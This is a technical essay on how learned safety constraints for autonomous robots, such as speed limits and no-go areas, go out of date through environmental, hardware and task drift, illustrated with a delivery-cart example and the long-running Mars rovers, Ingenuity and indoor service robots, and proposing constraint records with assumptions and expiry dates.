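# Keeping learned safety constraints valid during months of unattended autonomous operation

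## What a learned safety constraint is and why it goes out of date

A safety constraint is a limit on the states an autonomous machine may enter or the actions it may take, such as a top speed, an area of floor to avoid, or a minimum battery charge. In a learned safety constraint, the form of the limit or the numbers in it come from data, demonstrations or human feedback instead of a designer's decision. Machines often learn these limits where they work, because nobody at the factory knows how slippery a particular floor is or which rug its owner wants to keep clean. But most methods for safe control assume that constraints are set beforehand and then stay the same, according to *AnySafe* (2025), a paper on changing a robot's safety limits while it runs.

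A limit learned on site fits the conditions in which the machine gathered its data. Those conditions change over months as floors wear, brakes weaken, and owners ask for different work. The machine may keep enforcing a stale constraint, meaning one that rests on an assumption that no longer holds.

### The safe set, the barrier function and the filter

A machine can satisfy every limit now and still be certain to break one later. For example, a delivery cart that must not touch a shelf might be ten centimetres from it and rolling towards it at 2 metres per second. The cart has not touched the shelf, but no ordinary brake will stop it in time. Control theorists therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains the states that satisfy the limits now. The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which the machine can keep satisfying them, given its dynamics and controls.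 *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, does not count a state in the constraint set as safe if the machine is already bound to leave that set. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the safe set for a small car on a race track and found that it shrinks inward from the track's edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

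A barrier function condenses the safe set into a single number. It is a function h of the machine's state x, with h(x) ≥ 0 for safe states, zero on the edge and negative values outside. Let d be the cart's distance from the shelf, v its speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyres and floor, and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the brakes are strong enough to use all the grip there is, the shortest stopping distance is v²/(2μg), and a natural choice is

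h = d − v²/(2μg),

which is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. With μ = 0.6 and a speed of 2 metres per second, the cart needs 0.34 metres to stop.

Knowing h is not enough; something has to keep it from going negative. The standard condition restricts how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is a strictly increasing function that the designer picks, with α(0) = 0. It lets h drop quickly far inside the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the condition at the edge to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Some earlier versions required that h never fall anywhere, which is stricter than safety requires and would prevent the cart from approaching the shelf. With α(h) = κh, where κ is a positive constant, the condition for the moving cart is a minimum deceleration of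 μg(1 − κh/v). The cart need not brake while κh is at least v, and must brake as hard as it can when h reaches zero.

A safety filter enforces the condition. It sits between the controller that does the task and the motors, and at every control step it looks for the action u closest to the proposed action u_task that still satisfies the inequality:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

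If the proposed action is acceptable, the filter passes it on unchanged. For many machines, the filter's calculation is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in real time. A cruder filter does not intervene until the machine reaches the edge of the safe set, then switches to a full safety manoeuvre. Wang and colleagues note that this switching can make a machine jerk back and forth when the task controller keeps driving it to the edge.

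The mathematical guarantee is strong, but it holds only if the cart's tyres grip the way the model assumes. Designers allow for some error by leaving a margin between the limit they enforce and their estimate of the true limit. In one of Wang and colleagues' vehicle benchmarks, a filter kept the car safe in 98% of trials, and the car passed 125.5 gates on average. Raising the threshold on h by 0.05 brought safety to 100% and lowered the average by less than one gate. A margin can therefore have little effect on performance when the model is nearly right, but the benchmark doesn't show how large the margin should be after a season of wear.

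### Limits on expected cost

Machines that learn by reinforcement, meaning by trial, error and reward, often work under a different kind of limit. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each action c­hanges the machine's state, earns some reward and incurs some cost. The machine seeks a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible while the expected total cost of an episode stays within a budget:

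E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ budget,

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. The E stands for an average over all the episodes the policy might produce. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example that carries over directly to long deployments. Read each episode as a day. Ninety days at zero cost and ten days at a cost of 100 average out at 10, comfortably inside a budget of 25, although on each of the ten bad days the machine ran up four times the budget. The limit promises nothing about any single day. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is explicit on this point: even its high-probability guarantee concerns the expected cost and leaves individual runs free to exceed it. Single actions get no protection either, and a policy within its budget can still produce isolated unsafe ones, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime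 Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes.

It is less clear how bad the worst episodes get in practice. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and found that costs in the worst tenth of episodes were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But in eight of their nine combinations of algorithm and task, the average cost was also over budget, so the average alone would have revealed the failure. The exception was an algorithm called CPO on one task, where the mean cost was 19 against a budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. With stronger penalties, the navigation policies' reward collapsed before costs in the worst episodes came within budget. In simulated locomotion, several methods controlled those costs without giving up the reward.

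The average also applies only to the environment in which the machine estimated it. If the floor or the traffic changes, the same policy has a different expected cost, and the old estimate is no longer evidence that the policy meets even its original, weak guarantee.

### What a machine learns on site

Often the machine learns part of the model, such as the friction coefficient in the cart's barrier function, and the limit follows from it. It can also learn a disturbance model, which describes forces that the main equations leave out. Santos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, added a disturbance term to their robot's equations to cover effects such as wind or unmodelled tyre friction, and computed the safe set against the worst disturbance within a bound. They set that bound by hand, but a machine could estimate it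 from the difference between its predicted and actual positions. Wang and colleagues describe filters that update these parts of the model from new data, and barrier functions that a neural network learns directly from laser scans or, on rough ground, from elevation maps.

Other constraints come from people. In the system that Santos and colleagues built, a person tells the robot to avoid the area inside some caution tape. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, draws a box around that area in the camera image. The software projects the box onto the floor using depth readings, adds it to the map of forbidden areas and recomputes the safe set, starting from the previous solution to save time. The team ran the system on a real robot and in simulated homes, where the forbidden areas were an expensive rug and an exercise corner. People can also provide constraints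 through demonstrations. A person does the job, and an algorithm infers from the recording what the person was careful to avoid, such as spilling a drink near somebody.

Information from these two sources goes out of date differently, because the cart can measure friction again whenever it brakes but has no instrument for finding out whether the owner still minds about the rug.

### Drift

Drift is change over time from the conditions in which the machine learned the constraint. It can come from the environment, the hardware or the task.

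Environmental drift happens at several speeds. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018), a survey of robots deployed for days to years, distinguishes things that move while the robot watches, furniture that moves between its visits, and slow changes such as seasons, plant growth and wear to surfaces. One example of environmental drift is a newly polished warehouse floor, which the cart's tyres grip less well.

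Hardware drift is change in the machine itself, such as the cart's brake pads wearing thin. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after delivery, lists wear, damage and ageing among the reasons such robots need to adapt. Repairs can also cause drift. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), replacing a gripper can invalidate behaviour that no software rollback will restore. Even a better part may therefore leave the constraint out of date.

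In task drift, the job changes while the floor and the cart stay the same. For example, a cart that used to carry cardboard boxes is now loaded with open tubs of water, and a stop that was harmless to the boxes spills water into the aisle. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a filter restricted a robot arm's motion differently when the arm held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge.

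Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that several changes can happen at once, which makes it hard to identify what needs adapting. A cart may begin to stop late because the floor is slicker, its brakes are worn or its load is heavier. These causes need different remedies, and the stopping distance alone is not enough to identify which one is responsible.

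### Too loose, too tight or impossible to obey

Suppose the cart learned μ = 0.6 and polish has since lowered the true value to 0.3. The stopping distance at 2 metres per second has doubled to 0.68 metres, but the filter still computes 0.34. The constraint has become too loose, and the filter's own calculations don't show it. Half a metre from the shelf, the filter computes h as +0.16 when the true value is −0.18. Even if the cart brakes as hard as it can from there, it hits the shelf at about 1 metre per second.

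If the cart learned its friction in a wet week and the floor has since dried, the constraint is too tight. The cart keeps twice the distance it needs, which usually means it gets less work done, but the consequences can be much worse. In the update rule published by Santos and colleagues, the new map of forbidden areas is the old map plus whatever the robot has just detected, and no step removes an area. A coffee spill would therefore stay on the map after somebody had mopped it up. If the spill had blocked the only route to the charger, the robot would still refuse to cross the clean floor, and its battery would run out. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warns that fixed constraints can become either unsafe or overly conservative as conditions change.

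A constraint can also become infeasible, meaning that no available action satisfies it. Suppose the cart's brakes have worn until they deliver only half the deceleration μg that the barrier function assumes. At h = 0 the condition requires the full deceleration, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) calls this intrinsic infeasibility, where no permitted control can keep the machine inside the safe set, whatever barrier function is used. The paper distinguishes it from representational infeasibility, where suitable controls exist but the designer chose a poor h or α. In its one-dimensional example, the system can always stay between −1 and 1, yet halving the slope of α creates bands inside that interval where no permitted control satisfies the inequality. A new α will fix a bad representation, but worn brakes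 require a smaller safe set or replacement.

A machine can update its constraint correctly but too late to act on it. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) treats this as a separate failure from obeying an outdated limit. If the cart learns the true friction only when it is half a metre from the shelf, its h drops from +0.16 to −0.18 in one step, and it can no longer avoid a crash. Robust barrier functions, which allow for error in the model, and adaptive ones, which revise the model as data come in, both work better the earlier the warning comes.

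Tsai and colleagues make a similar distinction between protection validity, which is whether the active constraints still express the safety requirement, and protection viability, which is whether the robot still has a justified way to satisfy those constraints. One change can eliminate both, since the recovery plan may have relied on the same outdated assumption as the constraint.

### What "unattended" changes

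A technician on site could manage nearly all the problems described so far. People near a robot do a lot of safety work that seldom appears in descriptions of the method. Gao and colleagues discuss a system that raised a robot's success on four fast-moving tasks from 50 to 116 out of 120 trials, after at most ten minutes of practice on the real machine. The system still needed rewards written for each task, people to reset the scene, and an independent check on whether each attempt had worked. Without those people, the robot has to determine whether its attempts worked using the same sensors and models that may have drifted.

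During unattended operation, nobody replaces worn parts such as brake pads, so hardware drift accumulates, and nobody takes over when the safety filter can't find a safe action. Contact with human operators may be slow or absent. Kunze and colleagues cite extreme communication delays in space and the limits of communication through water as reasons why machines in those environments need autonomy.

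Without outside labels, the two most common errors are also hard to notice, for different reasons. A constraint that is too loose may look fine for months, until the cart happens to meet the shelf at full speed. A constraint that is too tight keeps the machine away from the states that would show the limit to be wrong, so its log fills with evidence consistent with the limit, even though somebody walking past would see at once that the floor was dry.

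Whether stopping is safe also depends on how soon help can arrive. In a staffed warehouse, a cart can usually deal with a problem by halting and calling for help. Tsai and colleagues point out that stopping can be unsafe even in a home, because a robot that abandons a job while holding a full container still has to put it down somewhere. Where no help will come for weeks, a halted machine keeps draining its battery, and it may be blocking a passage or standing where the next storm or tide will reach it.

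## Study what happened to machines that ran for months or years

Three NASA machines on Mars and two groups of indoor robots have worked long enough for some of their limits to go out of date. None was fully unattended, because engineers on Earth read the data from Mars and people in the corridors could push the indoor robots free. Designers or operators chose most of the limits, so these histories are only indirect evidence about limits that a machine learns for itself. They are still useful because people measured what went wrong and recorded when they noticed it. None of the machines worked at sea, where marine growth on the hull gradually changes how a vehicle handles, or outdoors through a winter on Earth, so they can't show how quickly limits go out of date in those conditions.

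### Ingenuity over the sand ripples

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built the Ingenuity helicopter as a demonstration that would make up to five flights in 30 days. It flew 72 times in almost three years. Radio signals take at least five minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so no pilot could steer it, and it had to work out its own position and speed. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025) describes the method. Ingenuity started with dead reckoning, which estimates where a vehicle is from where it was a moment ago and how it has moved since. Small errors add up quickly with this method. For example, if the measured acceleration is wrong by 0.05 metres per second squared, the estimated velocity is wrong by 0.6 metres per second after 12 seconds. Ingenuity corrected for this with an altimeter and a downward-looking camera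 that took 30 pictures a second. Software tracked pebbles and other features from one picture to the next, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, merged everything into one estimate.

The correction works only if the ground has features to track. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the designers had assumed flat terrain with plenty of texture, which was more than good enough for the first five flights. By the end of 2023 the helicopter had reached a region of steep sand ripples with few features.

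Ingenuity had trouble navigating on two flights before it crashed. According to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024), that flight, on 22 December 2023, crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand the helicopter had flown over. Travis Brown, the project's chief engineer, later said that the navigation was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70 but was still within the experience of earlier flights. On Flight 71, SpaceNews reported, the navigation trouble triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed its designers had allowed for, and bounced, apparently without damage.

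Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to help controllers work out where the helicopter was. It climbed to 12 metres and began descending after 19 seconds. About a second later, its software could no longer find enough features to track, and by 32 seconds it was on the ground and out of contact. JPL considers it most likely that the helicopter hit the slope of a sand ripple at high sideways speed and tipped so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped. Contact returned the next day, but the pictures showing the damage reached Earth six days after the flight. The data also fit other sequences. Fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 may have broken the blades just before touchdown, which would add a hardware fault to the environmental one.

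The first signs were therefore in the data 27 days before the last flight, and the emergency landing made them hard to miss. Comparing each flight with earlier flights is a weak test, because conditions can resemble those of earlier flights and still fall outside what the designers assumed. The emergency landing was the response to bad navigation, but it relied on the navigation system for velocity estimates good enough for a gentle touchdown.

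Curiosity, a rover that has been on Mars since 2012, also measures its movement by tracking features on the ground. *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* (Rankin, Maimone and colleagues) reports 94 failures in 20,682 attempts, some of them on similarly bland terrain. Unlike a helicopter, which has to come down, a rover that loses track of its position can stand still until someone on Earth fixes the problem.

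Engineers set Ingenuity's limit, but a learned limit could easily have had the same flaw. If the helicopter had estimated its safe descent speed from its first five flights, all its data would have come from flying over ground that suited its camera.

### How Curiosity's wheels wore out early

Curiosity's designers wanted the rover to last at least 23 months and drive at least 20 km. Each of its six aluminium wheels has a skin 0.75 mm thick, the thinnest that machining allowed, and 19 raised treads called grousers. The engineers had designed the wheels to keep working with considerable damage. They expected the skin to tear, and this affected how they interpreted the first signs of damage.

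Photographs showed damage to the Curiosity rover's wheels early in its mission. *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage* (Rankin, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lists a crack on sol 34 (a sol is a Martian day), which investigators later attributed to the landing, and a few pinholes on sol 275. On sol 411, in October 2013, pictures showed a puncture in the left front wheel. According to NASA's engineering lesson on the episode, this raised no concern because the engineers expected such wear. On sol 463, after 4.4 km of driving, the team found larger holes in two wheels, and six sols later it found more cracks in three. A full survey, finished on sol 490, revealed what Rankin, Maimone and colleagues call "a mission-threatening amount of damage".

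The larger holes appeared about six months after the pinholes and 53 days after the puncture. The engineers knew about the puncture, but they had no measured rate of damage to compare with the rate they had planned for. They began tracking the rate only after later inspections showed more wear than they expected.

A team of 13 specialists traced the damage to pointed, firmly embedded rocks of a kind that earlier rovers had not met, and to control software that turned every wheel at the same speed. *Terrain-adaptive wheel speed control on the Curiosity Mars rover* (Toupet, Biesiadecki and colleagues, 2020) explains why the wheel speeds mattered. Equal speeds make sense on flat ground, but a wheel climbing a rock has further to travel than the other five, which keep pushing it forward and can drive the point of the rock through the skin between two treads. The wheels were wearing out quickly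 because an assumption about the terrain had been wrong since the landing, so in this case hardware drift and a mismatch with the environment were the same problem.

Wear also differed greatly from wheel to wheel. By August 2021, the total length of the cracks in the left front wheel was 4.3 times that in the right front wheel, and the rear wheels had hardly any cracks. Rankin and colleagues have several hypotheses about the difference between the front wheels but no obvious explanation. A machine that learned a single wear rate for all six identical wheels would have badly misjudged the wear on most of them.

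### How often to look

A full wheel inspection on Mars takes two to two and a half hours. The rover photographs its wheels, stows its arm, rolls forward about 30 cm and repeats this until the cameras have covered the whole circumference. On Earth, an analyst spends about 15 minutes looking for major changes. The team then measures each crack by hand, which takes one to two weeks.

The team kept changing the inspection interval because inspections were burdensome. After the discovery on sol 463, it asked for quick pictures every 50 metres. It first planned full inspections about every 100 metres, then every 200 metres from early 2014. Wear slowed, and in late 2016 the team extended the interval to 500 metres. A few months later, JPL's *Breaks Observed in Rover Wheel Treads* (2017) reported that a routine check had found the first two broken grousers, both on the left middle wheel, which had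 broken within the previous 50 sols. The damage rate stayed steady for several more years, and in mid-2020 the team extended the interval again, to 1,000 metres. At Curiosity's historical pace of about 3 km a year, a new break could then go unseen for four months.

The team found a third broken grouser on the same wheel in April 2021, four years after the first two. By June 2022 there were five. JPL's *NASA's Curiosity Captures Stunning Views of a Changing Mars Landscape* (2022) reported that the team had gone back to inspecting every 500 metres, although the project manager said the wheels were holding up well. The team had estimated the longer interval from data, and that estimate went out of date when grousers began breaking again. PetaPixel's *There's an Even Larger Hole in the Wheel of NASA's Mars Curiosity* (March 2026) gave the interval as 1,000 metres, so either the team had lengthened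 it again or PetaPixel had repeated an old figure. New photographs showed that parts of one wheel had collapsed. NASA said the rover was still driving that August.

Even a sensible inspection schedule can fail when conditions interfere. In July 2018 a wheel inspection was 100 metres overdue because a dust storm was nearby and the team worried about dust settling on the camera lens. Pictures taken through the closed lens cover were too poor to use, so the team photographed the wheels from above, with the lens pointing more steeply downwards. An unattended rover would have needed a rule for what to do when an inspection was overdue and it could not safely open the lens cover.

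### What the drivers changed

While the specialists investigated, Curiosity's drive planners kept most drives under 30 metres, because beyond that distance they had trouble spotting dangerous rocks in the pictures. In January 2014 they formally restricted autonomous navigation, and did not allow it again in all types of terrain until August 2017.

The team also drove backwards as much as possible. This shifted wear from the front and middle wheels to the rear ones, which were in better condition. Further tests on Earth showed that the extra turning cancelled the benefit, so the team stopped preferring reverse on easy ground. A precaution adopted in a hurry can need correcting too.

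Other changes lasted. Geologists and planners chose a softer route, and drivers steered around sharp embedded rocks, which Rankin and colleagues consider the most effective measure. After tests on Earth, the team also approved traction control software that slows the other wheels while one climbs a rock. Toupet and colleagues measured an 18.7% drop in wheel motor current, which is related to the force on the wheels, over the software's first 3.6 km on Mars. Drives took 10% longer over that distance.

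Earlier tests had predicted 14 broken grousers on a single wheel after 24 km, but the worst wheel had three after 26.3 km. The rover had also moved onto easier terrain, so it is difficult to tell which change reduced the damage.

Most of Curiosity's other driving limits had little time to become outdated, because people set them again for each drive or part of a drive. They simulated the route on a 3D model of the ground and typically set the tilt limit slightly above the steepest angle in the simulation. The nominal limit was 30 degrees, but they set it at 12 for one drive with a predicted maximum of 8. The rover enforced these limits itself, while people decided whether they were still right. The rover's fault protection prevented or cut short 116 of 738 drives in seven years.

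### A damage forecast built from data

One of Curiosity's estimates came largely from data, and it is the closest thing in these cases to a learned constraint. In October 2015 the wheel team began rating types of terrain from 1 to 10 by how fast they damaged the wheels. The ratings combined crack measurements from Mars with tests of a three-wheeled rig on Earth, and planners could use them to forecast the wear on a route. Sand with small rocks that sink under the wheels scored 1 to 3, and the Murray Formation, the bedrock on the lower slopes of Mount Sharp, scored 6 to 10.

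Many of the scores were too high. In August 2017, with another 6 km of measurements, the team lowered the score for the Murray Formation to 2–6 and the score for caprock with embedded stones from 7–9 to 4–7. The wheels still wore more slowly than forecast. The team tried again to reclassify the terrain in 2019 but did not get a more accurate model, and it stopped using the ratings after an inspection late that year. It had used an overly pessimistic estimate for about four years, even though specialists checked the estimate against new measurements at every inspection.

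The drivers' caution changed the data, which was part of the difficulty. They avoided the sharp rocks in each type of terrain, so the wheels rarely met the conditions on which the terrain's score was based. Rankin and colleagues attribute the low wear partly to this careful driving. The scores were advice for planners, never a hard limit that the rover enforced, so a wrong score could lead to a poor route but could not strand the rover by itself.

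The operations team also used a machine-learning system on Earth to classify terrain and help decide which areas Curiosity should avoid. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues report that planners generally drew those areas by hand once scientists had found ways to identify safer ground. Curiosity therefore provides no long record of a learned classifier enforcing a boundary, though this change doesn't show that the classifier was wrong.

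### Requalifying parts before they fail

Engineers can test ahead of time how much use a part can take. Each of the Curiosity rover's wheels has a drive actuator (a motor, gears and a brake) rated for 15,000 revolutions. By August 2019 the rover had driven 21.3 km and its busiest actuator had turned 15,716 times. At that rate, about 0.74 revolutions per metre, the actuator reached its rated life at a little over 20 km, close to the distance goal for the whole mission. The team was confident about continuing because, before launch, JPL had run an actuator of the same type to twice its rated life, taken it apart and found no failure.

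JPL has since done similar work for Perseverance, which landed in 2021. In December 2025, when the rover had driven almost 40 km, JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) reported that engineers had certified its wheel actuators for at least another 60 km. Over two years, they had also evaluated nearly all of the rover's subsystems and concluded that these could operate until at least 2031. Brake tests were still under way then, and also when IFLScience published *Perseverance Just Completed a Marathon on Mars* in 2026. The brakes matter for the 60 km figure because, on Curiosity, a brake stuck closed would make its wheel drag even if the motor were healthy.

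No failure prompted this work, so no problem had gone unnoticed. The engineers set a new limit while the parts were still performing well. Their method suits parts they can duplicate and wear out on Earth. There is no duplicate of a particular warehouse floor to test, and the cart would have to measure the friction again after every polish, however far it had driven.

### Indoor robots and the people around them

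Buildings change faster than most of Mars because people move around, shift furniture, and open and close doors. *The STRANDS Project*, by Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, describes wheeled robots that worked in an office in Tewkesbury, England, and a care home in Vienna. They checked fire exits and looked for unusual events in the office, and guided visitors and assisted with walking therapy in the care home. Over four deployments in 2014 and 2015, they operated for a total of 104 days, covered 116 km and completed 8,444 tasks.

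The total consists of 43 separate runs, the longest lasting 28 days. In 2014 the team aimed for 15 days and reached seven, mostly because its own software crashed or locked up. In 2015 it aimed for 30 days. Of that year's seven runs, one ended when a decorator switched the robot off, two because of bugs in the team's software, and four because of faults in other software or hardware. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. None of the 2015 runs ended because a safety limit had slowly gone out of date. More ordinary problems ended them first, and no run was long enough to show much about drift over several months.

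The design also kept some drift from building up. The robots used a fixed map on which the team marked areas the robots must not enter, and walls and other permanent features kept their position estimates reliable. Each time a robot docked to charge, it reset its position to the dock's known location, so errors could accumulate only between visits. The robots learned from experience to predict things such as how long a route would take and whether they would get through. They used these predictions to plan, but people still decided which areas were forbidden.

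The robots needed a lot of help from people nearby, which the 28-day figure doesn't reflect. If something pressed a robot's bumper, a hardware cut-off stopped it from driving, and it had to ask someone to push it clear. Hawes and colleagues recorded 325 attempts at this recovery in the 2015 deployments, which lasted a total of about 62 days, or about five attempts a day. They counted an attempt as successful if the robot did not fail again within a minute or a metre, and 177 were. When a robot got stuck on carpet, it tried to free itself by commanding higher wheel speeds, which worked 16 times out of 263.

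A run continued when the robot received help it had requested. The team ended a run only after a failure the robot could not recover from, or when an expert had to step in without being asked. This is a reasonable measure for a robot in a busy office, but in an empty building, a similar robot with five bumper recoveries a day would probably have been immobile within a day or two.

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots, which escorted visitors and delivered messages, were in service for longer but had much shorter runs. Hawes and colleagues cite an analysis in which four CoBots covered 1,006 km over three years, in 3,199 runs that averaged 23 minutes. The robots could not charge themselves. *Model-Based Adaptation for Robotics Software* (Aldrich, Garlan and colleagues, 2019), co-written by some of the CoBots' developers, reports that after more than seven years of service, keeping the robots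 working as intended still took a lot of human effort, so they stayed mostly in the computer science building.

Much of the effort went into adjusting settings. A CoBot switches from one behaviour to another when its measurements cross certain thresholds, and even experienced roboticists found these thresholds hard to set. Values that worked in one building or on one robot could fail in another building or on another robot. Replacing a sensor meant finding out how much power it used and how its data affected the rest of the software. Trying every combination of settings was impractical, since four sensors with five on-off settings each already give about a million.

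People tuned these thresholds, but a robot that learned them on site would be fitting them to the same single building. It would also need a way to detect that they had stopped working. Aldrich and colleagues give the example of a user telling a robot that it should have asked for help sooner instead of wandering the halls for an hour. The robot had not violated any of its thresholds, and it was corrected by a person who could see that it was lost.

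### From engineered limits to learned ones

The engineered cases are good evidence that limits fail when a deployment continues after its assumptions stop holding, and that early signs of failure can look like normal operation. They are weaker evidence about how long a learned estimate stays valid. Curiosity's terrain ratings are the only measured example here, and people revised those ratings.

Investigators could also find out relatively easily what had gone wrong. They could compare the sand ripples with the terrain Ingenuity's designers expected, and could trace the wheel punctures partly to software that assumed flat ground. A neural network's estimate of where it is safe to drive doesn't come with a description of the assumptions behind it unless somebody records the conditions in which the network learned. The machines could detect immediate trouble, such as excessive tilt or a pressed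 bumper, but people worked out when the underlying limit or assumption needed to change.

| Machine | What changed or wore | Origin of the limit | Who was watching | How long the problem went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuity | Terrain lost the texture that navigation needed | Engineered | Team on Earth, using flight data | First signs came 27 days before the last flight; an emergency landing made them plain |
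| Curiosity's wheels | Sharp rocks punctured the skin | Engineered | Team on Earth, using photographs | About six months from pinholes to larger holes; 53 days from a puncture that raised no concern |
| Curiosity's terrain ratings | Easier ground and careful driving reduced wear | Estimated from data, revised by people | Wheel specialists on Earth | Nearly two years to the first revision; about four years to withdrawal |
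| Perseverance's actuators | Distance driven increased | Engineered | Test engineers on Earth | No failure; engineers extended the limit in advance |
| STRANDS robots | People, obstacles and equipment faults interrupted work | Engineered map and forbidden areas; learned route predictions | Building users and developers | Robots reported blocked movement themselves and asked for help |
| CoBots | Sensors, software and surroundings changed | Thresholds tuned by hand | Developers and building users | No overall figure; an hour in the developers' example |

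## Record what each constraint assumes and give it an expiry date

A limit's assumptions should be recorded when the machine learns the limit. They go in a constraint record, a short document or data file for one limit. The record describes the harm the limit should prevent, how the machine calculated the limit, and what has to stay true for the limit to work. It also gives an expiry date, after which the machine may not rely on the limit without a fresh check.

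*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) explains that a guarantee calculated for a model of a machine carries over to the real machine only if certain assumptions hold. If one fails, the mathematics is still correct but no longer applies, which is why a constraint's record should include its assumptions. Li and colleagues count a statement as an assumption only if some observation could prove it wrong, so they left out statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably". Anyone writing a constraint record can apply the same test to each line.

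### A record for one speed limit

Suppose the delivery cart now works in an open yard and must be able to stop within 2.0 metres if somebody steps in front of it. It rolls on for a delay of t = 0.3 seconds before the brakes act, so its speed v must satisfy

v·t + v²/(2μg) ≤ 2.0.

The highest speed from which the cart can stop within 2.0 metres is v = √((μgt)² + 4μg) − μgt, where μ is the coefficient of friction, g is gravitational acceleration and t is the delay before braking. The cart learned μ = 0.6 in summer, which allows 3.40 metres per second. In winter, when μ is 0.25, the cart needs 3.38 metres to stop from that speed, and it would hit a person 2.0 metres away at about 2.6 metres per second. The safe winter speed is 2.48 metres per second.

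The record starts with the hazard (hitting a person who steps out), the formula and the learned value, followed by the training data and their dates. The data entry should be as specific as "The cart made 40 hard stops between 3 and 14 July, on dry concrete, with new tyres and an empty bed, and none in the north corner or after rain." An entry like "μ = 0.6, from braking tests" is too brief to be useful. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robot safety, recommends recording the hardware, the sensor set-up, the task conditions, any human help, and known gaps in the data. The gaps are especially useful here because they show that the cart has never braked hard on a cold, wet yard.

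The longest part of the record lists the assumptions, how each could change and what would reveal the change.

| Type | Assumption | How it could change | What would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Friction is at least 0.6 everywhere in the yard, and the ground is level | Rain, frost, leaves, worn tyres, a new route with a ramp | The wheels lock or skid in a hard stop, and the cart takes longer to stop than predicted |
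| Sensing | The cart detects a person at least 2.0 m away | Dirt on the lens, low sun, a knocked sensor | The measured distance to a fixed post disagrees with the map |
| Actuators | The brakes can use all the available grip | Worn pads, a sticking caliper | The cart slows too little although its wheels keep turning without skidding |
| Timing | The brakes act within 0.3 s of detection | A software update, an overloaded or overheated computer | The logged time between detection and the start of braking grows |
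| Task | The load can withstand a hard stop, and 2.0 m is still the right distance | Open tubs of water instead of boxes, a new rule from the owner | A different load weight or a new job description; for a change of mind, only a message from the owner |

A slippery floor or weak brakes can cause a long stop, and you can usually tell which by checking whether the wheels skid. That test is worth recording in advance, since nobody will be there to work it out later.

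Research papers tend to be much more explicit about some of these rows than others. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time safety. Of the labels they assigned, 53.8% were for assumptions about the model, 8.5% for sensing and perception together, and less than 6% for timing. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare, even though the systems often contained such networks. The survey covers published papers, which have page limits, and working engineers may keep better notes.

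Leaving out timing would be a serious mistake for the cart. At 3.40 metres per second, it covers 1.02 metres of its 2.00-metre stopping distance during the delay, slightly more than it covers while braking. If a software update lengthened the delay to 0.5 seconds, the cart would need 2.68 metres to stop on the same dry concrete where it learned its limit. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis, along with measurable statements about noise, delay and missing data. One paper in their survey assumes that at most k measurements are missing in any run of m, which software can check by counting.

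Each assumption also needs instructions for checking it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying which signal the machine reads and how often, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to settle the matter. For friction, the cart could make a hard test stop every morning and compare the measured μ with the value used to calculate its current speed limit. If the measured value is lower, the cart must lower its speed limit before its next trip. Its software may do this by itself, but raising the limit again could require approval from a person or a separate test.

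Without these links, a machine can have many monitors that test the wrong things. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) found that earlier methods for checking safety during operation were generally only weakly connected to design-time verification.

### How much time a margin buys

Suppose friction in the yard falls evenly from 0.6 to 0.25 over 150 days, or by r = 0.0023 a day. If the cart calculates its speed limit for some lower friction μ_a, the limit stays safe for

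T = (0.6 − μ_a)/r days.

The margin is the gap between 0.6 and μ_a, and T is the latest defensible expiry date. A bigger margin reduces speed immediately but postpones the expiry date.

| Friction used to calculate the limit | Speed limit (m/s) | Speed given up | Days until the limit becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.40 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 3.30 | 3% | 21 |
| 0.50 | 3.20 | 6% | 43 |
| 0.40 | 2.96 | 13% | 86 |
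| 0.30 | 2.66 | 22% | 129 |
| 0.25 | 2.48 | 27% | 150 |

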